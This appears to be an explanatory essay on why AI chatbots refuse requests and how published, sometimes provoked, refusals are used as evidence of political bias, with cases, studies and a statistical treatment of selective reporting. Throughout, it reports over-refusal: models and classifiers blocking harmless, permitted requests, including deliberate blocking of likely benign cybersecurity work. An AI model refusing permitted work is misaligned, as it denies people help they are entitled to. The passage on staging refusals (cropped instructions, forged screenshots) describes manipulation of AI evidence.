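# How provoked AI refusals are used as evidence of bias, and what that implies for safety design

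## AI refusals and the argument about provoked grievance

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests, in whole or in part. Companies want refusals mainly where an answer could help someone do harm, for instance by writing malicious software. But chatbots also refuse requests about politicians, elections and other public controversies, and users post screenshots of those refusals as proof that the company is biased or practises censorship. Some of those users were trying to get a refusal. How strong the evidence is depends heavily on what causes refusals, and the cause is not as obvious as it seems.

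AI models refuse requests in different ways. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, and recorded how they declined. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 typically wrote a sentence beginning "I'm sorry, but". Its successor GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message about limited access "for safety reasons", and DeepSeek's system returned the words "Content Exists Risk". Some responses failed to repeat the text and gave no sign that anything was missing. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent depending on the model. These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to repeat Wikipedia text.

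### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. People then converse with the model and grade its answers, and the developer trains it to give more of the kinds of answer they liked. A model can learn to avoid a topic this way even if nobody wrote a rule against it. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* offered this as a possible reason why ChatGPT, in February 2023, declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one for Joe Biden. Raters would have marked down incendiary answers, and because a lot of online writing about Trump is incendiary, the model may have failed to distinguish Trump from the vitriol about him. Semafor also reported, without naming a source, that OpenAI had never made a rule or run any training aimed at Trump. The explanation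 is plausible, but it is a guess, and OpenAI's own staff could not identify the cause.

Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec on how its models should behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values, knowledge and judgement that the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI (2025) says that under the Spec, models follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer. Some rules are hard limits that no user can lift, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, while others are defaults, such as tone, that a user can change by asking. OpenAI has described the Spec's chapter on limits as covering every reason it intends its models to have for refusing, so a refusal with no basis in that chapter is a fault by the company's own standard.

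Such faults are to be expected, because the Spec describes a target. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why OpenAI's models miss it. Training lags behind changes to the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the rules. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. A critic therefore cannot infer from a refusal that a rule required it. To show that its model is even-handed, a company needs more evidence than an even-handed rule.

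Some apparent refusals come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block some requests it knew were likely benign, in order to keep a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. To the user, this looks like the model refusing a reasonable request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so words that the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, a less capable Claude model then answers, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic did not always give notice. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised for its handling of one set of Fable 5 safeguards, which covered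 work on developing advanced language models, and made them visible after complaints.

Finally, whoever deploys the model can restrict it. A company or agency that builds a product on a model usually adds standing instructions, the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of the effect. With no system prompt, the model refused 0.09 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. On the company's own site, Claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, it refused 0.47 percent. (The comparison is slightly untidy, since the first figure mixes answers with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode and the second has only answers with it.)

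A recent American case shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from outside. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on the website America.gov. Asked about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it replied that federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. A Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, posted a screenshot of its statement that Biden had won. A day later the chatbot refused to answer the fraud question, replying: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, attributed the change to the White House. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot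 who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers while others got refusals. Given the timing and the wording, the most likely explanation is a new instruction from the deployer. But outsiders could only infer this, even though they rarely get such a clear before-and-after comparison.

The model's stated reason for refusing doesn't help much either. In the first round of tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and cited the length of the text in 103 of those cases, although OpenAI's models repeated many longer texts. Other refusals cited copyright, which makes little sense for Wikipedia, whose licence permits copying.

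### Over-refusal

Any of these causes can make a model refuse a request that the developer's own rules would allow, which is called over-refusal. The standard example, which appears in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process". The question is about stopping a running computer program, but it contains the word "kill" and can be misread as being about killing a snake. Training a model to reject more of the dangerous requests tends to make it reject more harmless ones that look similar.

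Wording seems to be a large part of why models refuse safe requests. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) identified the words that set off false refusals in four models from Meta's Llama family, then either told the models to ignore those words or rephrased the request. Both changes led the models to answer many more safe prompts while largely preserving their safety protections. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless criminal-law requests and found that a claim of legal authority made refusals more frequent. A user who honestly explains a professional purpose may therefore be refused more often than one who gives no explanation.

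Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, from 2025, has 80,000 in ten categories. Using its own prompts in seven languages, Anthropic found that over-refusal on Claude.ai ranged from 0.47 percent for Opus 5 to 1.54 percent for Sonnet 5, another recent model. Opus 5 refused none of 300 harmless prompts about elections on Claude.ai. Anthropic was testing its own products, and its figures exclude the separate filters, so users may well see more blocks than these rates suggest.

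Refusals are easy to find even if these low rates are accurate. At a rate of 0.47 percent, someone who sends 500 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects should expect two or three refusals. Among millions of users, some will get one without trying.

### Why the same prompt can get two answers

A chatbot writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely choice, and a number called the seed fixes the series of draws. If one answer opens with "I'm sorry" and another with the title of the poem, the rest of each tends to follow from its opening.

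*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much randomness in sampling affects refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and had another AI model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. Some of these requests varied only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from about 25 percent to 11. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5 to 12 percent of requests still received mixed labels. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware probably account for some of these, and inconsistency in the labelling model for others.

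The models wavered most where the rules are blurry. Their responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while their responses to requests about self-harm hardly changed. Larsen did not test political requests as such, though one might guess that they are closer to copyright requests in stability. He also used only harmful requests, and his models were much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The percentages therefore don't apply to a leading chatbot asked about a senator, though the mechanism does.

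Random variation in refusals matters most for the comparisons that people often post, in which a chatbot refuses a request about one politician and grants the same request about a rival. If a model refuses each request 10 percent of the time, someone who tries each once will get one refusal and one answer 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though the model treats the two requests alike.

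An answer can also change because a company has revised its model or filters, which companies often do without announcing it. Dai and colleagues repeated their test at regular intervals and found that GPT-4.1 refused substantially more text related to Israel in August 2025. They suggested a link with concern over the war in Gaza, but the timing is the only evidence for it. A user with one screenshot cannot tell whether an answer changed because of a revision or by chance.

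### The argument in five premises

Complaints about refusals borrow much of their language from older disputes about social media. In both cases, a private company's opaque policy limits what people can read or publish, but the differences are large. A platform that removes a post takes down something a person wrote, and a ban cuts that person off from an audience. A refusal denies one person text that does not yet exist, and that person keeps the account and can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. Other people see the refusal only if the recipient publishes it. Semafor drew a similar contrast in 2023 between social media, where people judge which posts to remove, and chatbots, whose answers go to one individual at a time.

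That last step is where the worry about provocation begins. Provocation here means making a request in the hope of a refusal, so as to publish the result. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some people seek refusals in order to publish them.
2. Audiences read a published refusal as stronger evidence of bias than it is.
3. That reading creates grievance, distrust and political pressure.
4. Aggrieved people move to less guarded systems and become more extreme there.
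5. Developers should therefore change how they refuse and what they disclose.

Complaints about provoked refusals can still be true. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. An activist who had provoked those refusals to embarrass Anthropic would still have found a real difference in treatment. Where refusals do reflect bias, developers have a reason to remove it whether or not anyone provoked them.

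The premises can also fail independently. The fourth requires people both to move to another chatbot and to adopt more extreme views, which are separate events. If it fails, distrust and political pressure alone could still give developers reason to change their refusals, but the case would then be about public confidence rather than radicalisation.

The evidence is uneven. Documented incidents show that people seek out and publish AI refusals, and tests on AI models bear directly on how much a single refusal can prove. Evidence on how audiences interpret a refusal must come partly from experiments on claims of censorship and bias, including claims about social media. Political pressure on AI developers is also documented. In July 2025, as Dai and colleagues note, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies should contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and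 "ideologically neutral". It is harder to show whether published refusals helped bring about such measures.

The claim about migration and extremism has the least support from AI research. It rests on studies of what happened after social media companies banned people and groups, but a person whose poem a chatbot declined to write has lost far less than a person who lost an account and its followers. The recommendation to developers has the same weakness, although it has some direct support because user studies of chatbots have generally found that people prefer refusals that include an explanation and offer an alternative. However, preferring such a refusal doesn't mean that a person won't want to post it.

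## What counts as provoking a refusal

A refusal counts as provoked here if the person asking hoped to get one and publish it. The wording of the request often doesn't show whether they did. A chatbot could receive the same request, "Write a poem admiring Donald Trump", from a supporter who wants the poem, a reporter checking a rumour, or an activist who hopes for a refusal.

These people differ in what they would do with an answer. The supporter would read the poem. If the chatbot declines, the supporter may post an angry screenshot, but didn't plan to when asking. A reporter is usually checking a claim that is already circulating, and has a story whether or not the claim is true. An auditor fixes the prompts and counting rules in advance and reports all the results, including the answers. A provocateur has no use for an answer and, after getting one, will probably try another prompt.

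People can have more than one purpose. An auditor may privately hope to embarrass a company, and the fixed rules are there partly to stop that hope from shaping the result. Advocacy groups such as the conservative Media Research Center also test chatbots, and a tester with an openly political aim can still follow an audit's rules. Looking for failures is not suspect in itself. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the company put its AI search summaries through "robust red-teaming efforts" before launch, meaning that testers tried to make the product fail. Like activists, they wanted to find failures, but their purpose was to let Google fix them.

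### The Trump and Biden poems

On 31 January 2023 Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, saw that someone on Twitter had asked ChatGPT for poems about Trump and Biden. He asked it for a poem admiring each man. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that ChatGPT praised Biden but refused to praise Trump, on the grounds that it was inappropriate to glorify people "associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements". Brechter objected that this description also fits Biden. The fact-checking site Snopes published the same finding that day.

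The famous version came a day later, when a Twitter user asked for a poem about Trump's "positive attributes" and ChatGPT replied that its programming ruled out content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) noted that it described Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Semafor put the post's views at 29 million. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then ran Twitter, called the matter "a serious concern". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that the company was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust them, and that this was "harder than it sounds". He did not explain the refusal. If Semafor's unnamed sources were right that OpenAI had no rule about Trump, the critics had found a real difference in treatment, but those who blamed a deliberate instruction were wrong about its cause.

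Other people repeated the test over the following weeks and got a different excuse nearly every time. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, ChatGPT said it had no "personal opinions or political bias" and offered to write an objective poem about Trump's legacy instead. The Daily Beast reported that the Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed viewers a refusal in which ChatGPT said it lacked the capacity for opinions about any specific person. Both reports quote the same couplet from the Biden poem, so these tests may not be independent. When The College Fix, an American site that covers universities, tried it, ChatGPT said it could not admire or criticise "any political figure", then wrote five stanzas on Biden less than a minute later.

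The Daily Beast noted that some commentators had no trouble getting a Trump poem. *The politics of AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, confirmed the disparity in mid-April 2023 but found in early May that ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump. Chance, small differences in wording and a revision by OpenAI could each explain some of these differences in results. Still, several testers found the same disparity over about ten weeks, which is much stronger evidence than a single screenshot.

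It is harder to tell whether anyone provoked the refusal. Hardly anybody needs both poems, so a person who asks for both is making a comparison. That person is unlikely to be a disappointed Trump supporter, but could be a curious user, a reporter or an activist. Brechter behaved mostly like a reporter. He printed ChatGPT's reply, warned that two names gave only a "tiny understanding" of the model, and admitted that after trying a few more he still could not tell which names it would refuse. But his article also asked readers to email in any biased responses they had received. Readers who had received two equally flattering poems had nothing to send, so the appeal could only gather evidence of bias.

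### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google enabled its chatbot Gemini to create images of people. Around 20 February Frank Fleming, a writer for the conservative satire site The Babylon Bee, asked it for an image of a pope and got a South Asian woman and a Black man. In his post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he announced a "new game" in which players had to get Gemini to draw "a Caucasian male", which he had not yet managed to do. The pope images received more than 85,000 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes.

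Other users joined in. One asked for the American Founding Fathers, then for more historically accurate ones, and reported that the results became less accurate. The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) described right-wing users "prodding and testing" the system. At least one person seems to have tried it out of disbelief, writing "I assumed people were exaggerating" in a post quoted in Creative Bloq's *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet* (2024). That person got non-white Founding Fathers on the first attempt.

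Many of the best-known screenshots don't show a refusal. When asked for a pope, Gemini drew one, but the image didn't resemble any pope in history. Gemini also refused some requests outright. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it would draw Black, American Indian and Asian people on request but declined to draw white people. Critics tended to conflate the two problems. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told Gemini's product lead Jack Krawczyk, "You straight up refuse to depict white people". Krawczyk had conceded an "oversight" to Fox News. But in the exchange quoted in BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'*, he defended showing a range of people whenever a prompt was open-ended.

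Google paused all images of people on 22 February. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The second was that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was rejecting harmless prompts as sensitive, which is over-refusal by the company's own account. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* described a more specific mechanism, in which Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity before drawing anything. That explains the pope images well, but Raghavan's point about excess caution seems to better explain a flat refusal to draw a white person.

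The critics were therefore right that Google had built in diversity on purpose and that Gemini treated requests for images of white people differently. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group. Platformer also thought the refusals looked like a bug rather than a policy.

Fleming's post comes close to a documented provocation. By calling the exercise a game, he told his followers that Gemini's failures were the entertainment, and they posted more examples. But that he hoped Gemini would fail is only inferred from the joke, since he literally invited people to succeed. The defect, which Google admitted within days, existed regardless of his motive.

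The screenshot spread well beyond people complaining about a product. House Republicans reposted a newspaper cover about the affair with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Bowes (2024) followed Fleming's image to the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan in *‘It’s Over! White People are Finished’*. Users there wrote more prompts to prove that Gemini was racist, and one claimed that Jews had made it racist on purpose. Racism was common on that board long before Gemini, and a single thread can't show that the image changed anyone's views.

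### Copilot and the reports on Gaza

A refusal can also cause lasting anger in someone who only wanted the answer. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to summarise two published works on the use of AI in the Gaza war: a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli military, and a report from the think tank SETA. Copilot refused both requests, citing "blocked content".

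El Touny often used chatbots for summaries and had never had one refuse like this. She assumed at first that every chatbot would decline such a sensitive subject, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, from Musk's company xAI, all summarised the material without a warning. Before submitting her paper she tried Copilot again, in case the refusal had been a one-time error, and it refused again. When she asked why, it replied vaguely, and she had to press for a fuller answer.

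Nothing in this suggests that she wanted a refusal. She writes that safety measures are "of utmost necessity", and she would have accepted a content warning or an age check. By her later attempts, she was testing Copilot and meant to publish what happened. One person can thus start as an ordinary user and become an investigator. But the complaint began with her first request, which she made because she wanted a summary.

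Her sincerity doesn't make the refusal better evidence of political bias. El Touny attributes it to a block on sensitive geopolitical material and to filters for graphic content, but she is interpreting a very short message. She doesn't report asking Copilot to summarise similar reports about another war. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the refusal came from a rule about Gaza, a rule about violent images, or a technical problem with those two documents. The results from the three other chatbots do at least show that those products had no such block.

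El Touny follows this incident with a history of censorship covering ancient Rome, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books and the Soviet press. One unexplained refusal was enough to prompt this discussion, and nobody had set out to create a grievance.

### The AfD and Germany's hate speech law

Social media has a longer record than AI of people who may have sought punishment, and journalists have examined their motives more closely. The closest precedent comes from Germany, where the NetzDG law took full effect on 1 January 2018. It required social media companies to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. On New Year's Eve the Cologne police had tweeted greetings in several languages, including Arabic. Beatrix von Storch, a leading politician in the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), asked whether the police meant to appease "barbaric" hordes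 of Muslim rapists. The Economist's *Germany is silencing “hate speech”, but cannot define it* reports that her tweet disappeared the next day, along with her entire account for 12 hours. Her colleague Alice Weidel defended her in similar language, and Twitter deleted that post too. The two then appeared in a party advertisement with red tape over their mouths.

The most direct testimony that AfD politicians sought removals is in *Germany's Attempt to Fix Facebook Is Backfiring* (Kinstler, 2018). Mirko Hohmann, a technology-policy researcher in Berlin, told Kinstler that when party members wanted to be provocative, they wrote something borderline illegal, took a screenshot, posted it and waited to "see if it gets deleted". This matches the definition of provocation almost exactly, but Hohmann was an outside observer, and the article does not tie his remark to any particular post.

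The other evidence is weaker. It fits a party that was pleased with the removals, but it does not show that von Storch or Weidel hoped for them when they wrote. The Irish Times' *Germany* (2016) reported on an AfD strategy paper that urged "careful planning" in order to be politically incorrect, but planning to offend does not imply wanting posts deleted. Ahmad, Amann and colleagues (2018) wrote in Der Spiegel that a ban seemed to have become "some sort of status symbol" in the party, and quoted Jens Maier, one of its members of parliament, comparing a charge of incitement to Germany's highest civilian honour. The broadcaster DW reported that the party decided to use von Storch's tweet as propaganda after screenshots of the deleted post had begun to spread.

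According to Ahmad and colleagues, AfD members also "triumphantly" posted emails in which Twitter said it had reviewed one of their reported posts and found no problem. They treated these clearances as vindication, just as they treated removals as proof of censorship. This limits what one can learn by asking what a person would have done with an answer, because a skilled campaigner may have a use for either outcome. Twitter had acted in only a few cases, as the party's own spokesman conceded, although users had reported almost every tweet by the party's leaders.

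The party's complaint still had some substance. Twitter also suspended the satirical magazine Titanic, which had parodied von Storch, for more than 48 hours (Martin, 2018, *Satire magazine back on Twitter after ban*). Germany's newspaper publishers joined the AfD in protesting that the law let Twitter censor legitimate opinions, according to DW's *FDP, Greens and Left call to replace hate speech law*. Der Spiegel's reporters thought the law had little to do with the penalties, since it does not provide for temporary bans and Twitter had recently tightened its own rules. If so, the AfD was wrong to blame the law for the removals, though they were sometimes excessive.

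The written record is clearer for *Plandemic*, a 2020 video full of false claims about the coronavirus, but it shows that the video's makers expected a removal, not that they wanted one. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Distributed Amplification* quotes the video's website, which asked visitors to download it and upload copies elsewhere "to bypass the gatekeepers of free speech". The makers later promoted a sequel by citing its expected removal. The director, Mikki Willis, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the Ojai dad who made the most notorious piece of coronavirus* (2020) that he had made the video "to go viral" and had chosen shocking branding to get attention. He did not say that he wanted platforms to take it down.

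### Why intent is hard to establish

Outsiders usually have only a screenshot, which shows a request and a reply but not how many other requests the person made or what they were hoping for. Companies have more information but still have to guess at intent. When odd answers from Google's AI search summaries spread online in May 2024, Google could see the searches themselves but still hedged about their purpose, writing that it had seen nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results".

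Sometimes there is better evidence, such as a public announcement like Fleming's or an internal strategy paper. A full log of someone's attempts would also help, but even that can mislead. Partway through, the log of a provocateur rewording a request until the chatbot refuses could look much like that of a frustrated user rewording it until the chatbot answers. For example, one person in a small survey by El Touny asked ChatGPT a question about American AI policy, which it declined on safety grounds, and then reworded the question until ChatGPT answered.

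Companies should therefore be slow to dismiss a complaint as a provocation. If Google had dismissed the Gemini posts that way, it would have left a serious defect unfixed.

### How people can stage a refusal

The simplest way to fake a refusal is to crop out whatever prompted it. Brookings began each of its political tests by telling ChatGPT to reply only "Support" or "Not support", according to whether the facts supported a statement. ChatGPT then answered "Support" to the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right. Brookings printed the instruction, so readers can take it into account when judging the answer. Without the instruction, ChatGPT would look as if it had volunteered a one-word political opinion.

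A user can just as easily produce a refusal by telling the chatbot to decline everything about one party, asking for a poem about its leader, and taking a screenshot of only the last exchange. Some chatbots also let users save instructions that apply to every conversation, and these need not appear in the screenshot.

Readers can miss a prompt even when it is visible. In one of the 4chan screenshots that Bowes describes, a user asked Gemini for ancient Carthaginians "showcasing diverse genders and ethnicities". Gemini drew dark-skinned sailors and market-goers, and the user offered the pictures as evidence of bias against white people. A reader who saw only the pictures would not know that the prompt had asked for diversity.

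Chatbots will also write a refusal on request. To illustrate better ways of refusing, El Touny had Gemini write a sample refusal with a short disclaimer and Copilot write a sample request for verification. She labelled both "created for research purposes". Without that label, they could easily be mistaken for genuine responses.

Finally, anyone can forge a screenshot by first changing the web page's text in their own browser. A refusal is particularly easy to fake because it is often one stock sentence. In 2024, Google complained of "a large number of faked screenshots" of its search summaries. Quartz reported that these circulated alongside genuine ones, including advice to put glue on pizza. Those were bad answers rather than refusals, but readers face the same problem with both, because absurd results that are real make the fakes more believable.

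The best check is for other people to try the exact prompt, as they did with the poems and with Gemini. A failed attempt to reproduce the result proves much less. Someone who first asked for the Trump poem in May 2023 might have got it straight away and wrongly concluded that the January screenshots were forgeries.

### When a provoked refusal reveals a real fault

A model responds to the text it receives, not to the user's unstated motives. Refusing a request that the developer's rules allow is an error, regardless of who asks or why. Whether a provoked refusal reveals a fault therefore depends largely on the request. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and posts the refusal, the post shows that a safety rule works. But a model has a defect if it refuses to make a picture of a white person and accepts the same request for a Black person.

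The German removals included both kinds of case. The Cologne police filed a criminal complaint over von Storch's tweet, and Twitter had at least an arguable reason to act on it. Ahmad and colleagues describe Titanic's parodies as "clearly legal". The AfD could cite both removals as censorship, but its case was much stronger for the magazine's parodies than for its own politician's tweet.

Motive affects what a person chooses to publish. A provocateur may have tried fifty prompts and posted only the one that failed. The screenshot can be genuine, but it doesn't show the other forty-nine attempts, so readers can't tell from it how often the fault occurs.

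## What a refusal can prove about bias

A genuine screenshot of a refusal shows that a model declined one request on one occasion. People who post such screenshots usually claim more than that. They may claim a disparity, meaning that the model treats requests about one side differently from requests about the other. They may also claim bias, which is a disparity that the relevant facts don't justify, or intent, meaning that somebody wanted the difference.

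Counting refusals is enough to establish a disparity. Showing bias also requires an argument that the two requests were alike in the ways that matter. If a chatbot will joke about one politician but not about another who was murdered last week, it treats them differently, but most people would think the difference justified. Showing intent requires evidence from outside the chatbot's answers, such as a written rule, a system prompt, a law or a statement by someone involved. Intent doesn't imply bias, because a company can deliberately treat two requests differently for a good reason.

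Researchers who study refusals are wary of inferring intent from them. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that nobody can fully discern what a decision-maker intended. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals "censorship" whether or not anyone intended them, because they think outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal was intended.

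The form of a refusal gives a small clue to its cause. Noels and colleagues distinguish error messages and stock denials, which probably come from a moderation rule, from refusals the model writes itself, which probably come from its training and may be partly random. A stock message like Copilot's "blocked content" is therefore somewhat better evidence that somebody built a block, though it doesn't show what they meant to block.

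### Why one published pair proves so little

Imagine two models. The fair model refuses 2 percent of requests about either of two parties, A and B, at random. The biased model refuses 10 percent of requests about A and 2 percent of requests about B. A supporter of party A tests each model with 100 pairs of requests, looking for a pair in which the model refuses only the request about A. The two requests in each pair differ only in the party they name.

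With the fair model, any given pair has a 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 percent chance of coming out that way. The chance that at least one of 100 pairs does is 1 − (1 − 0.0196)¹⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, compared with over 99.9 percent for the biased model. The supporter will very probably have a screenshot to post whichever model they test.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the screenshot should change a reader's mind. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the screenshot, it is roughly 1.00 ÷ 0.86, or 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a reader who thought the two models equally likely should now put the chance of bias at 54 percent instead of 50.

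Now suppose the supporter instead reports the full count, and the model refused 10 of the 100 requests about A. The biased model is about 4,600 times as likely as the unbiased one to produce exactly ten refusals, since (0.10 ÷ 0.02)¹⁰ × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)⁹⁰ ≈ 4,600. The same reader's probability that the model is biased should rise from 50 percent to 99.98 percent.

The count for party B matters too, even though both imaginary models refuse B at the same rate. Without it, nobody can rule out a third model that refuses 10 percent of requests about everyone, which would annoy users but treat both parties equally.

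The screenshot is weak mainly because of selective reporting, which means running many tests and publishing only the striking ones. If the supporter had run a single pair and promised to publish it whatever happened, the same screenshot would have a likelihood ratio of 5. The ratio falls as the number of unpublished attempts rises:

| Pairs tried | Chance of an A-only refusal, fair model | Chance, biased model | Likelihood ratio |
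|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 64% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 63% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 86% | over 99.9% | 1.2 |

The reader sees the same picture in every row. After 100 hidden attempts, the ratio could not exceed 1.2 even for a model that refused every request about A, because the biased model's chance can't exceed 100 percent.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If 100 people each try one pair and only those who get a one-sided refusal post it, the public sees the same thing a single selective tester would have shown them. AllSides' appeal for readers to send in biased responses worked this way. With the fair model, the same 100 pairs have about a 74 percent chance of containing both an A-only refusal and a B-only refusal, so campaigners on each side could post a genuine screenshot of a one-sided refusal from an even-handed chatbot.

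These figures depend on the assumed refusal rates, and a one-sided refusal is stronger evidence of bias when the model rarely refuses. If the fair model refused only 0.1 percent of requests, 100 pairs would yield an A-only refusal less than 10 percent of the time, and a screenshot could have a ratio of about 10.

### What repeating the request adds

A refusal that recurs on every try is much stronger evidence than a single one. If the fair model refuses at random 2% of the time, the chance that it refuses the same request five times in a row is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Random refusal remains an implausible explanation even if someone searched through 100 prompts to find that request.

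However, the biased model in the example would also refuse five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Five refusals are so unlikely under either explanation that a reader should suspect neither describes the model, and that something in this prompt triggers a refusal nearly every time. The trigger could be the party's name, or an innocent word that resembles a dangerous one, as in "How to kill a python process". To find out, a tester has to try other names in the same sentence and the same name in other sentences.

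The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study in which Claude would criticise some leaders but not others, tested every prompt five times, providing the repetition that screenshots lack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against China's leader, Xi Jinping, and none of the five for a flyer against Trump. If the model had been equally likely to refuse either request, the chance of this exact split would be at most 1 in 1,024. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the Board found a similar pattern for other leaders.

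### What has to match in a pair

Paired prompts are the standard way to look for disparities, but the two halves are hard to match. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects that have similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. The researchers ask for a positive and a negative case for each subject. They then compare the tone and helpfulness of the answers, because a model can agree to both requests and still do one badly. But Obama and Reagan governed decades apart, and a model may have learned very different material about them.

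Wording can also spoil a comparison. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models matched political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs among seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent among three closed models. If a tester writes each half of a pair in that side's own vocabulary, the test therefore measures the model's response to the vocabulary as well as to the politics.

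Models' answers also vary with who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirmed that six models answer more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts, but its experiments indicate that part of this lean is a response to who the tester appears to be. The lean is real under test conditions, though it may not carry over to users who come across differently.

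Sometimes two prompts match in form, but one describes a less believable situation. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used paired prompts about international conflicts and counted how often a model fully refused one version and not the other. This happened in 18 percent of pairs with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, 3.8 percent with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and none with a Google Gemma model. The researchers think the models were rejecting hypothetical premises as false rather than favouring a country, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, the disparity doesn't come from the favouritism critics would assume, though users whose prompts are refused still get no analysis.

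### Political slant in the answers

Many people who post refusals cite them as a sign that the chatbot leans left. Researchers have tested that claim mostly by studying chatbots' answers, not their refusals, and their results broadly support it for American politics.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Musk's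 company xAI had the second strongest, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased output.

The study's most persuasive finding is the agreement between parties, because Democrats have little reason to imagine a slant in their own favour. But as Hall acknowledges, the study measured perception, and people can perceive a correct answer as slanted. This is less of a problem for questions like whether to keep the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and disagree about values.

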